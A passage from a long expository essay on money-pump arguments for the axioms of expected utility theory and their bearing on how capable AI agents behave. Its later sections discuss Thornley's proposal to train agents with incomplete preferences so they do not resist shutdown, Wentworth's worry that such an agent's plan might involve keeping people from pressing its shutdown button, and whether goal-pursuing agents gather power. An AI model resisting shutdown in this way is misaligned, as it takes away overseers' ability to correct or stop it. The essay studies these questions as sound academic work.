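A better escape is to look ahead. If she knows that the dean will make these three offers, she can use backward induction, which means starting from the last offer and working backwards. At the third offer, she would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer would thus leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for $20, which she considers a good deal. She accepts it and refuses the second offer, so the pump fails.

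The dean can defeat this strategy by changing the offers. She again starts with A, and the negotiations end as soon as she accepts an offer.

1. She can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B at no cost.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C at no cost.

At the third offer she would take C, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus $20 and B. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

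A weakness of backward induction is that it usually requires people to trust their own future choices even after they have made a mistake. This version of the pump, which Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020, doesn't. Suppose the candidate could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would still be rational there and would take C, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake after all. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. She would take B there, so refusing to pay at the first offer would have been a mistake after all. So if she is rational, she must pay at the first offer.

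The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that the candidate could instead defend herself by avoiding, whenever possible, any option that might lead to a result she would reject if she could choose directly among all the results. She would then refuse to pay for A, since A itself is among those results. Gustafsson answers that the proof above applies to her too. He also constructs a pump from gambles in which both of her initial options lead to results she would reject, so the rule gives her no reason to refuse.

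### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. Imagine a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and can't detect a difference of one lump of sugar. He is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but he can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. His preferences violate Transitivity even though his strict preferences don't form a cycle. The dean's offers don't work against him, because he doesn't have to exchange one cup for another that he likes equally.

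Gustafsson's first solution is to break the ties with small charges:

- He prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for free, because he can taste the difference.
- He prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 1 cent, because they taste the same.
- He prefers two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents, for the same reason.

This is a cycle, so the dean's method now works. But the method assumes that a small charge always settles a choice between things a person likes equally, which is a special case of Transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a version of his pump for Completeness applies to it.

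His second solution uses gambles. Suppose a spinner can land on red, white or blue.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The first gamble is better than the second on red, and the coffee drinker likes them equally on the other colours. The second is better than the third on blue, and the third is better than the first on white. If he prefers a gamble that is better on one colour and as good on the others, his preferences form a cycle. This argument avoids the problem with the two trips, but it relies on a principle closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle may seem to assume part of what his argument for Independence is meant to establish.

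Neither solution covers an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. A trader could let it choose between A and C, then, if it took C, charge it a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. But if the agent looked ahead, it would see that taking C leads to A minus 2 cents, so it would take A at once. Gustafsson excludes this case by assuming Completeness, which he defends separately.

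### A pump for Independence

Suppose a game-show contestant prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. We can represent the second choice with two tickets and the roll of a die.

| Ticket | Die shows 1–4 | Die shows 5–6 |
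|---|---|---|
| Million ticket | $1 million | Nothing |
| Coin ticket | A coin toss for $3 million | Nothing |

The tickets differ only if the die shows 1–4, and in that case she would rather have the million. But before the roll she prefers the coin ticket, which violates Independence.

In the simplest pump, she starts with the million ticket. The host offers to swap it for the coin ticket if she pays $100, and she does. He then rolls the die. If it shows 5 or 6, the game is over. If it shows 1–4, he offers to replace the coin toss with $1 million for another $100, and she pays again.

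| Die | If she had kept the million ticket | After her trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $1,000,000 | $999,800 | $200 |
| 5–6 | $0 | −$100 | $100 |

She loses money however the die lands, about $167 on average. But if she looks ahead, she will realize that the coin ticket is just an expensive way of getting the million ticket back, so she will refuse the first trade.

The host can again redesign the game. In a version Gustafsson traces to the economist Peter Hammond, the player starts with the coin ticket and faces up to two choices.

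1. Before the roll, she can pay $100 to stop the host making any more offers.
2. If she doesn't pay and the die shows 1–4, she can exchange the coin toss for $1 million at no cost.

She knows that she would take the million at the second choice, so refusing to pay amounts to holding the million ticket. She prefers the coin ticket even if it costs her $100, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have had the same ticket and $100 more, however the die and the coin landed.

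Gustafsson uses a longer game of this kind against people who make the Allais or Ellsberg choices, which cost them nothing on their own.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The contestant's choices in these games depend on how she plans. A naive chooser picks the plan she likes best and starts on it, without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. A resolute chooser picks the plan she likes best and sticks to it.

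| Chooser | Starting with the million ticket | Starting with the coin ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays $100 for the coin ticket, then another $100 for the million if the die shows 1–4 | Refuses to pay, then takes the million if the die shows 1–4 |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the million ticket | Pays $100 to stop further offers |
| Resolute | Pays $100 for the coin ticket and keeps it | Refuses both offers and keeps the coin ticket |

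In the second game, the naive chooser pays nothing but carries out the plan she liked least at the start. Only the resolute chooser carries out her favourite plan in both games. The pump therefore works as an argument for Independence only if being resolute is irrational.

### Does the rest of the tree matter?

The case against resolute choice relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Under this principle, once the die has shown a 3 and the contestant must choose between a coin toss and $1 million, it no longer matters that she might have rolled a 5 or that she had a plan.

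Hammond used a stronger principle, that a rational agent follows whatever plan it would pick if it could choose directly among all the available plans. The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that this principle and backward induction belong to different views of what it is to pursue one's ends. Backward induction suits someone who tries at each moment to get what she then prefers, while Hammond's principle suits someone who tries to do well by the preferences she had at the start. The contestant can't do both after rolling a 3. Gustafsson replies that this conflict is what is wrong with her, since expected-utility agents never face it. But his reply works only if both views state requirements of rationality, and a resolute chooser accepts only the second. Gustafsson's own pumps rely on a weaker principle than Hammond's, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept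 for free.

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected Separability and defended resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and objects to each.

| How the contestant keeps to her plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She still prefers the million but keeps the coin toss | It is irrational to choose what you like less, all things considered |
| Adopting the plan makes her prefer the coin toss | She escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes |
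| Adopting the plan makes her unable to take the million | This is an extra option that the game did not include, and the host could make it costly |
| She has a higher-order preference for keeping to plans | Her ordinary preferences should already include everything she cares about |
| She cares about keeping to plans, so "coin toss, as planned" is a different outcome from "coin toss" | Having made a decision in the past is no reason to care about it now |
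| She keeps to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it | She prefers the million, so she abandons the plan |

The last version does not help the contestant, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps, who may have no preference for abandoning a plan.

The first version is the most direct challenge to the argument. Before the roll, the contestant has a good reason to plan to keep the coin toss, because that plan lets her refuse to pay the $100. Gustafsson grants that this reason may be compelling then, but says it no longer applies once she can take the million. This fits her own reason for liking the coin ticket. She liked it because she might get nothing either way, but after she rolls a 3, she can have $1 million for certain.

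Still, if the die shows 5 or 6, she ends up $100 richer if she is resolute than if she is sophisticated. If it shows 1–4, she gets a coin toss for $3 million either way, but pays the $100 only if she is sophisticated. So being resolute leaves her better off in every case, and we can't criticize her for losing money. We have to say instead that it is irrational to act against her present preference, even as part of a plan that served her well. Someone can accept this principle and still violate Independence, as the sophisticated chooser does, so Separability is not the same as Independence. But if someone violates Independence because she thinks it matters what else might have happened, she already has a reason to doubt Separability.

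The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. This new preference seems reasonable, and it depends on a toss that is already over.

Gustafsson responds that she cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes fully, we don't need to refer to the past. But the candidate could then say that "keeping A after paying for nothing" is a different outcome from "keeping A at a lower salary", and refuse to pay the dean. To prevent this, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it is reasonable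 to care about fairness, but not to care for its own sake about whether someone has pumped you, because what you could have had earlier is a sunk cost. This claim about what people may reasonably care about is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the need to avoid loss.

Some writers on AI reject Separability for artificial agents too. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that Separability leaves agents without the memory they need to commit to a plan. That is too strong, since an agent may remember its plan as long as the plan alone doesn't give it a reason to act. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a strong case against Separability because agents can avoid exploitation by taking into account the options they have turned down.

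### Why Continuity is different

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. He violates Continuity. If he held a gamble that would give him two bars but carried a risk of death, he would give up half a bar to remove the risk, however small it was.

Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". The candy lover makes a fixed payment to remove a risk of death that can be as close to zero as we like. He does get something for his money, so the argument also needs the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed price when the chance of getting anything in return is arbitrarily small. Gustafsson concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for what you could have kept for free.

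No ordinary money pump could show that rationality requires Continuity. He describes an agent that always gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. This agent can satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence while violating Continuity, and no series of trades leads it to a sure loss. He also accepts that his argument is compelling only if the agent has no rationally permitted infinite differences in preference. Someone who considers death infinitely worse than losing a candy bar can therefore resist the argument.

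### What the arguments assume

Each of his arguments relies on the axioms he has already defended.

| Axiom | Other axioms that the argument assumes |
|---|---|
| Completeness | None |
| Transitivity | Completeness |
| Independence, in the form the theorem needs | Completeness and Transitivity |
| Continuity | Completeness, Transitivity and Independence |

Thornley infers that if Completeness fails, money pumps don't establish any of the other axioms. This is true of the axioms in the form the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs, but money pumps can still support weaker versions. The argument against cycles doesn't need Completeness, and the pump against the contestant needs neither Completeness nor Transitivity, because her two preferences go in opposite directions. The theorem also requires ruling out someone who prefers the million to the coin toss but is indifferent between the two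 tickets. To pump him, the host would have to reduce the million slightly, so that he still prefers it to the toss but now prefers the coin ticket to the million ticket. Inferring that new preference from his indifference requires Transitivity.

The pumps for Transitivity and Independence also assume Separability, some foresight, and an agent willing to pay a little for what it prefers. Gustafsson counts even trades that nobody will ever propose, because he thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to meet.

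A common objection is that money pumps prove too much. In one example, a trader endlessly offers an agent more money, but an agent that accepts every offer must return everything and pay a fee. Anyone who takes each improvement therefore loses money. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would not accept every offer, because if it expected to, it would do better to refuse the first. However, wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later, so even an expected-utility agent must choose a dominated strategy in this game. He concludes that only exploitation, not every failure to collect a sure gain, is a sign of irrationality. The first premise of the coherence argument covers dominated strategies in general, so it needs the same restriction to separate expected-utility agents from others.

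### Omohundro's derivation

Fifteen years before this book, Omohundro tried to derive all of expected utility theory from the requirement that an agent have no vulnerabilities. He presented the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

Thornley identifies two errors in the derivation. The first is that it ignores Completeness. As a result, Omohundro treats the absence of cycles as if it were Transitivity, and assumes that any transitive preferences put all the options in a single order. A candidate who prefers one job to another only when it both pays more and has more prestige is a counterexample. Her preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, but she would not rank any of the dean's three contracts above another, and raising one salary slightly would not change that.

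The second error is that the derivation ignores Continuity. For choices with known probabilities, Omohundro offers what he calls a simpler variant of Green's 1987 argument. But Green assumed Continuity and all the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except Independence, and claimed to provide "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

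## Whether preferences must be complete

A job candidate who prefers one contract to another only when it offers both more pay and more prestige cannot rank two contracts if one offers more pay and the other more prestige, so her preferences violate Completeness. Aumann called this axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory in a 1962 passage that Lederman describes as famous in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). He doubted that rationality requires a definite preference between every two lotteries. Bales, Cohen and Handfield write in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are very common in ordinary life, yet orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them.

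### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference between two options. An agent that is indifferent will prefer either option once it is slightly improved, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences may still have no preference after the improvement. So on his view, an agent that has to take one of two options and doesn't reliably take the same one isn't necessarily indifferent between them, and completeness isn't trivially true.

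Suppose someone may take either of two pots, each containing ten one-dollar bills, and she prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the first pot, she will take that one, and if we instead remove a dollar from it, she will take the other. Any change, however small, settles the choice, so she was indifferent between the original pots.

Now suppose she can choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and again she has no preference. She would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but she may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. In that case she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. She may pick one arbitrarily if she has to, but that doesn't make her indifferent.

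No utility function can represent a preferential gap. She has no preference between the album and either the egg or the egg with a dollar, so all three would need the same utility. But she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

A gap is also different from uncertainty about what something is worth. An expected-utility agent might not know how much it would enjoy the album, but it would still assign the album an expected utility. If that equalled the egg's, adding a dollar to either option would make the agent prefer that option.

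### A pump that permits a loss

Ruth Chang suggested a money-pump argument for Completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose a woman owns an egg and knows that a dealer will make her two offers.

1. She can exchange the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she can exchange the album for the egg by paying a dollar.

She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she may accept the first offer. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg but is a dollar poorer than if she had never traded.

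However, her preferences don't force her to lose the dollar, because she could refuse either offer without acting against any of them. The job candidate with cyclic preferences could avoid her loss only by acting against a preference, since at every step she preferred the choice that led to it.

One could still argue that preferences are defective if they even allow a sure loss. Thornley answers that an agent can rule out the loss by adopting a policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the woman has given up the egg for the album, she will not pay to get the egg back.

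### Why the policy never requires acting against a preference

Such a policy would be a poor defence if it sometimes made the agent take what it liked less. Thornley proves that this never happens under three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can use backward induction.

Suppose an agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. The policy could make the agent act against a preference only by forbidding the option it prefers. Say the agent prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because it is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would see that both B and C are worse than A, so it would take A and never reach the second choice.

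The argument extends to any finite number of options. If a forbidden option were better than a permitted one, the permitted one would also be worse than something the agent had turned down, so it would be forbidden too.

An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may still lose money. Thornley says we can then blame its ignorance instead of its preferences. An expected-utility agent could also lose money this way.

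The policy does conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson's pumps assume. It lets someone who was given the album pay a dollar to exchange it for the egg, but forbids the same exchange to someone who traded the egg for the album. But violating Separability is a smaller sacrifice for the woman than for the game-show contestant who sticks to her plan, because the woman only has to turn down a trade she had no wish to make, while the contestant has to keep a coin toss when she would rather have $1 million.

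The policy also fails to prevent some missed gains, because it depends only on the past. Suppose the second offer is to exchange the album for the egg *plus* a dollar. If the woman refuses the first offer, she keeps the egg and misses a free dollar. Thornley later proposed a broader rule, Caprice. It forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence would lead to something the agent prefers, and lets the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest.

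Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result with a similar rule. At each choice, the agent may pick any available plan that is not worse than another plan that is open to it now or was open earlier. In place of full transitivity, Petersen assumes only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. He shows that an agent following the rule never chooses a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen.

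This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers, even when the agent faces chance events as well as choices. For naive choosers, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Sophisticated choosers instead need Petersen's extra condition about earlier plans, because they can still miss a sure gain if they only discard plans that are currently worse than others.

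### Is there a coherence theorem after all?

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems by offering to construct one. He would exploit cyclic preferences with the usual money pump. If an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent's preferences would give it no reason to object. Once these pumps had established Transitivity and Completeness, the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument.

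Thornley answered that the first money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which is less than Transitivity requires. The second money pump works only on an agent that accepts every swap it has no preference against, and an agent following his policy would refuse some of those swaps. Without Completeness, the complete class theorem also doesn't apply.

Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock and saying that the theorem doesn't apply to it because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies but that we can't describe as Bayesian. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which satisfies Completeness. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a single preferential gap. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do. Petersen's rule answers this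 by specifying which plans the agent may choose, although it doesn't settle whether anyone is likely to build such an agent.

Yudkowsky also said that we should care about whether an agent is dominated, not whether we can represent it as an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley pointed out that an agent is an expected-utility maximizer only if we can represent it as one, so anyone who predicts that advanced agents will be expected-utility maximizers has to care about both.

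Part of this dispute is about words, like the earlier complaint that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. We could turn Chang's pump into a theorem by listing its assumptions about trading as premises, including that the agent ignores what it has already turned down. The result would be a coherence theorem in roughly Yudkowsky's sense, but it would not cover agents that follow Thornley's policy.

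One commenter raised the better objection that Thornley's agent drops Completeness but needs foresight, backward induction and a special policy instead. Thornley agreed. He also accepted that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is very close to an expected-utility agent, but added that an agent can have any number of gaps and might then behave quite differently.

### Subagents with vetoes

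Wentworth had earlier modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. The committee accepts a trade only if at least one subagent gains and none loses, so it can never trade its way back to an option it has given up.

John Wentworth was trying to understand financial markets. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he explained that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not be an expected-utility maximizer. He attributed this to path dependence, meaning that what a market will accept depends on its history.

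In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract part of this view. The AI researcher Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the subagents could do better by making a contract with each other, and that this contract would tend to make the committee's preferences complete.

Their example is about two friends who share a pizza and get different utilities from the toppings.

| Friend | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
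|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Say the restaurant is equally likely to bring them mushroom or anchovy. If they get anchovy, the next table always offers to swap it for pepperoni. If they get mushroom, there is a 20 per cent chance that the next table offers to swap it for anchovy. They get no other offers.

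| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| John gives up his veto, and David has a 1 in 5 chance of giving up his | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

David won't agree to the second row because he would lose his anchovy pizza too often. In the third row, they solve this with a random draw when they sign the contract. The chance of anchovy is the same as when they both keep their vetoes, but a 10 per cent chance of mushroom becomes a 10 per cent chance of pepperoni. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they both gain, whatever their exact utilities are.

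If the draw removes David's veto, the pair ranks the toppings in a single order: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise they still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but a utility function that assigns those two equal value fits all their remaining choices.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is used to detect. An agent whose preferences don't have this pattern has a utility function, at least over the outcomes in question. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable because the agent has a reason to change them, and that only a utility maximizer has no such reason.

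Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. It requires David and John to have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and it assumes that the subagents are short-sighted when they vote on trades but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. In the comments, Wentworth accepts that the contract may bring no gain if one of the trades has no chance of coming up, for example because it would mean undoing something irreversible.

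### Thornley's reply to the contract argument

Thornley objects that the veto is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto leaves them with mushroom. Under the Caprice rule, they make both swaps without needing a contract, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

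Thornley argues against Wentworth and Lorell that an agent that can foresee the better sequence of trades can follow the Caprice rule and take it. An agent that can't foresee it will never find out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Their argument still applies when a far-sighted designer chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent. Thornley calls this a "cool result", but it doesn't show that agents will complete their own preferences.

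Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades will come up. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery. Suppose an agent that swaps mushroom for anchovy has a 50 per cent chance of then being able to get pepperoni, which it would take. Swapping the mushroom then means choosing a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom and follow the Caprice rule as before.

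Even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, and will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, choosing B would later let it get an improved A. In the second, choosing A would later let it get an improved B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always choose B, would therefore not help. The designer benefits only if one situation is more likely than the other.

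In the restaurant, David and John could also gain without a contract by comparing complete plans before the pizza arrives. Both prefer the plan in the third row to keeping their vetoes. This plan also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John. Under these weights, mushroom is worth 4/3, and anchovy and pepperoni are each worth 7/3. If they can randomize, every undominated plan maximizes a weighted sum of this kind. Someone who saw them follow a single plan could therefore mistake them for an expected-utility agent.

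### Do the gaps disappear over time?

Wentworth raised a related worry that the woman might end up with complete preferences after all if she follows the Caprice rule. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she refuses to pay a dollar to reverse the trade, so she now behaves as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Each arbitrary choice might add another preference like this. Thornley granted that her preferences could become complete this way, but only after she had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

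The question matters to Thornley because he proposes, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but don't resist being shut down. If the preferential gaps closed as an agent made choices, it could start to resist shutdown.

Petersen calls the process "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. The agent picks a plan at the start and then carries it out. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but we can't infer that it prefers hay to water.

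Unexpected choices are harder to handle. Suppose the woman refused to trade the album for the egg and a dollar, thinking that this was her last decision. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album. She has no preference between the egg and the album, but she has to refuse, because the egg alone is worse than what she turned down.

Petersen proves two limits on this effect, leaving chance events aside. If the unexpected choices don't introduce new outcomes, the agent remains as free to choose arbitrarily as it was at the start. If they do, we can sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes from the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

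The second limit is less reassuring than it may seem, because it assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Suppose the woman would take the egg plus $10,000 over the album. She can also compare the egg plus $10,000 with the egg alone, so by this assumption she could compare the egg with the album. The limit therefore covers only gaps that no amount of money could close. Lederman notes that people who defend incomplete preferences generally think a large enough improvement does settle the choice.

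Wentworth also objected that Petersen had only moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the beginning. The agent chooses a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. If the plan involves keeping people from pressing its shutdown button, it hardly helps that another plan would have been equally acceptable.

Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that can't compare A with B might choose B today and, offered the same options again, choose A tomorrow. Anyone who had inferred a preference for B would have predicted the second choice wrongly. He added that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to stop the agent from interfering with the button, and that he had not yet worked out how they combine with his own rule.

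Wentworth's objection is serious for the design of agents that allow shutdown, where the agent's behaviour is what matters. But it doesn't save the first premise of the coherence argument, that every agent that avoids dominated strategies has preferences we can represent with a single utility function. Petersen's agent avoids dominated strategies, yet no single utility function predicts which options it would be willing to choose in every situation.

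### Sets of utility functions

According to Lederman, the dominant approach among economists who drop Completeness is to keep the other axioms and replace the single utility function with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. If the functions rank the lotteries differently, the agent has no preference between them.

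Suppose the woman has two utility functions, and each extra dollar adds 1 to both.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 80 |
| Album | 80 | 100 |
| Egg and $1 | 101 | 81 |
| Egg and $21 | 121 | 101 |

The two functions rank the egg and the album differently, and they still do if we add a dollar to the egg. If we add $21 instead, both rank the egg higher, so she prefers the egg with the $21 to the album. The set of functions therefore shows both that there is a gap in her preferences and how wide it is.

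When the agent has to supply its own probabilities, these may also vary across the set. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* starts with axioms for choices that involve both known chances and uncertain states. Without Completeness, the axioms yield a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. At least one member of the set splits into a probability function and a utility function that doesn't depend on the state. To ensure that every member does, Nau needs a stronger version of state independence, the condition that also caused problems for Savage.

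Lederman shows that this approach has an odd consequence. Suppose a shopper likes apples and oranges but often can't decide how many apples an orange is worth. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. Now someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide which of these trades she makes.

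On average she would gain one apple and one orange. If each of her utility functions is a weighted sum of the fruit, and only the weights differ between functions, all of them favour the coin toss. So she prefers the toss to her present stock, although she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to that stock.

Lederman finds this implausible, because she will get only one of the two results. He proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that, given a rich enough range of outcomes and some natural assumptions, this principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete. He then constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance but weakens Independence.

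A defender of sets could answer that the shopper doesn't need to settle the exchange rate to see that the toss is a good deal, because it has a positive expected value at every rate she is considering. This reply is convincing if the gap in her preferences comes from disagreement between precise standards that she takes seriously. If she has no such standards, it is less clear why it should matter to her that the toss is good at every rate. Either way, someone who gives up Completeness can't assume that the case for Independence is unaffected.

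Researchers have also begun to look for incomplete preferences in data. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that people may be unable to compare some options. They show how to bound these utilities using only the total number of people who choose each option. With suitable additional data, economists can also use their method to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply it to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

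In AI, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using vectors or ranges of utilities to model people who can't reduce their values to a single scale. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a more formal reason to do so. They study an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. They prove that if she is fully rational, the assistant will always be willing to defer to her.

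A person may have to choose between options she can't compare. For example, companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that they can't decide. She may then choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. An assistant that assumes her preferences are complete will interpret the reversal as a mistake and treat her as less than fully rational, and the guarantee that it defers to her no longer holds. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the assistant's model of her must allow for incomplete preferences.

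Their argument concerns the preferences that an assistant attributes to people, so it doesn't show that the assistant's own preferences would be incomplete. They also give up Continuity to solve the shutdown problem, so that no amount of success at the assistant's other tasks could outweigh the instruction to shut down.

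## What the arguments imply about how capable agents behave

Writers on AI usually expect expected-utility agents to pursue goals and gather power. If someone found a money pump that established Completeness, every agent that avoids dominated strategies would have to be an expected-utility agent, but we would still need to know whether such an agent would do these things. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems imply neither, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility.

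### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. A history is a complete record of what happens, including the robot's actions. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 to all others.

Suppose the robot can act at two moments, and a lamp may come on between them. The robot twitches both times, whether or not the lamp comes on.

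| What the robot does | Utility if the lamp comes on | Utility if it stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Twitches twice | 1 | 1 |
| Twitches, then keeps still | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps still, then twitches | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps still twice | 0 | 0 |

If the lamp comes on with probability p, twitching twice has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, and the other three plans have an expected utility of 0. So the robot maximizes expected utility for any p. If it kept still after the lamp came on, we would only have to move one of the 1s to that outcome.

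The method also works for the diner who pays a penny to end up with the slice of pizza he started with. We give a utility of 1 to the evening on which he makes exactly those trades. A description of this kind fits every possible pattern of behaviour, whereas the "as if" objection was that several descriptions fit the same preferences. Knowing that such a description fits a particular machine therefore doesn't help us predict what the machine will do.

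This is consistent with the finding that no utility function can represent a preferential gap, because that finding concerns utilities attached to things like the egg and the album. We can still give a utility of 1 to the whole history in which the woman trades as she does. The choice between these two kinds of utility creates a dilemma for the coherence argument. If utility depends only on things like eggs and albums, the claim that capable agents maximize it is informative, but the theorems don't establish it. If utility can depend on whole histories, the claim is true of every agent, however it behaves.

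Shah thinks people may well build machines that pursue goals, so he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. But he thinks the reasons for expecting such machines have to come from facts about how people build machines.

### Coherence over time

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, largely agrees with Shah. He points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. Once one of those outcomes happens, the agent's other preferences may change. Someone who has just won $1 million, for example, will probably care less about the next prize. But predictions about AI concern what an observer will see a machine do over time, so they need a different definition of coherence.

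Ngo considers two definitions of an outcome. In the first, outcomes are states of the world at an instant, and a coherent agent always acts to maximize the total value of the states it expects to pass through. In the second, outcomes are whole histories.

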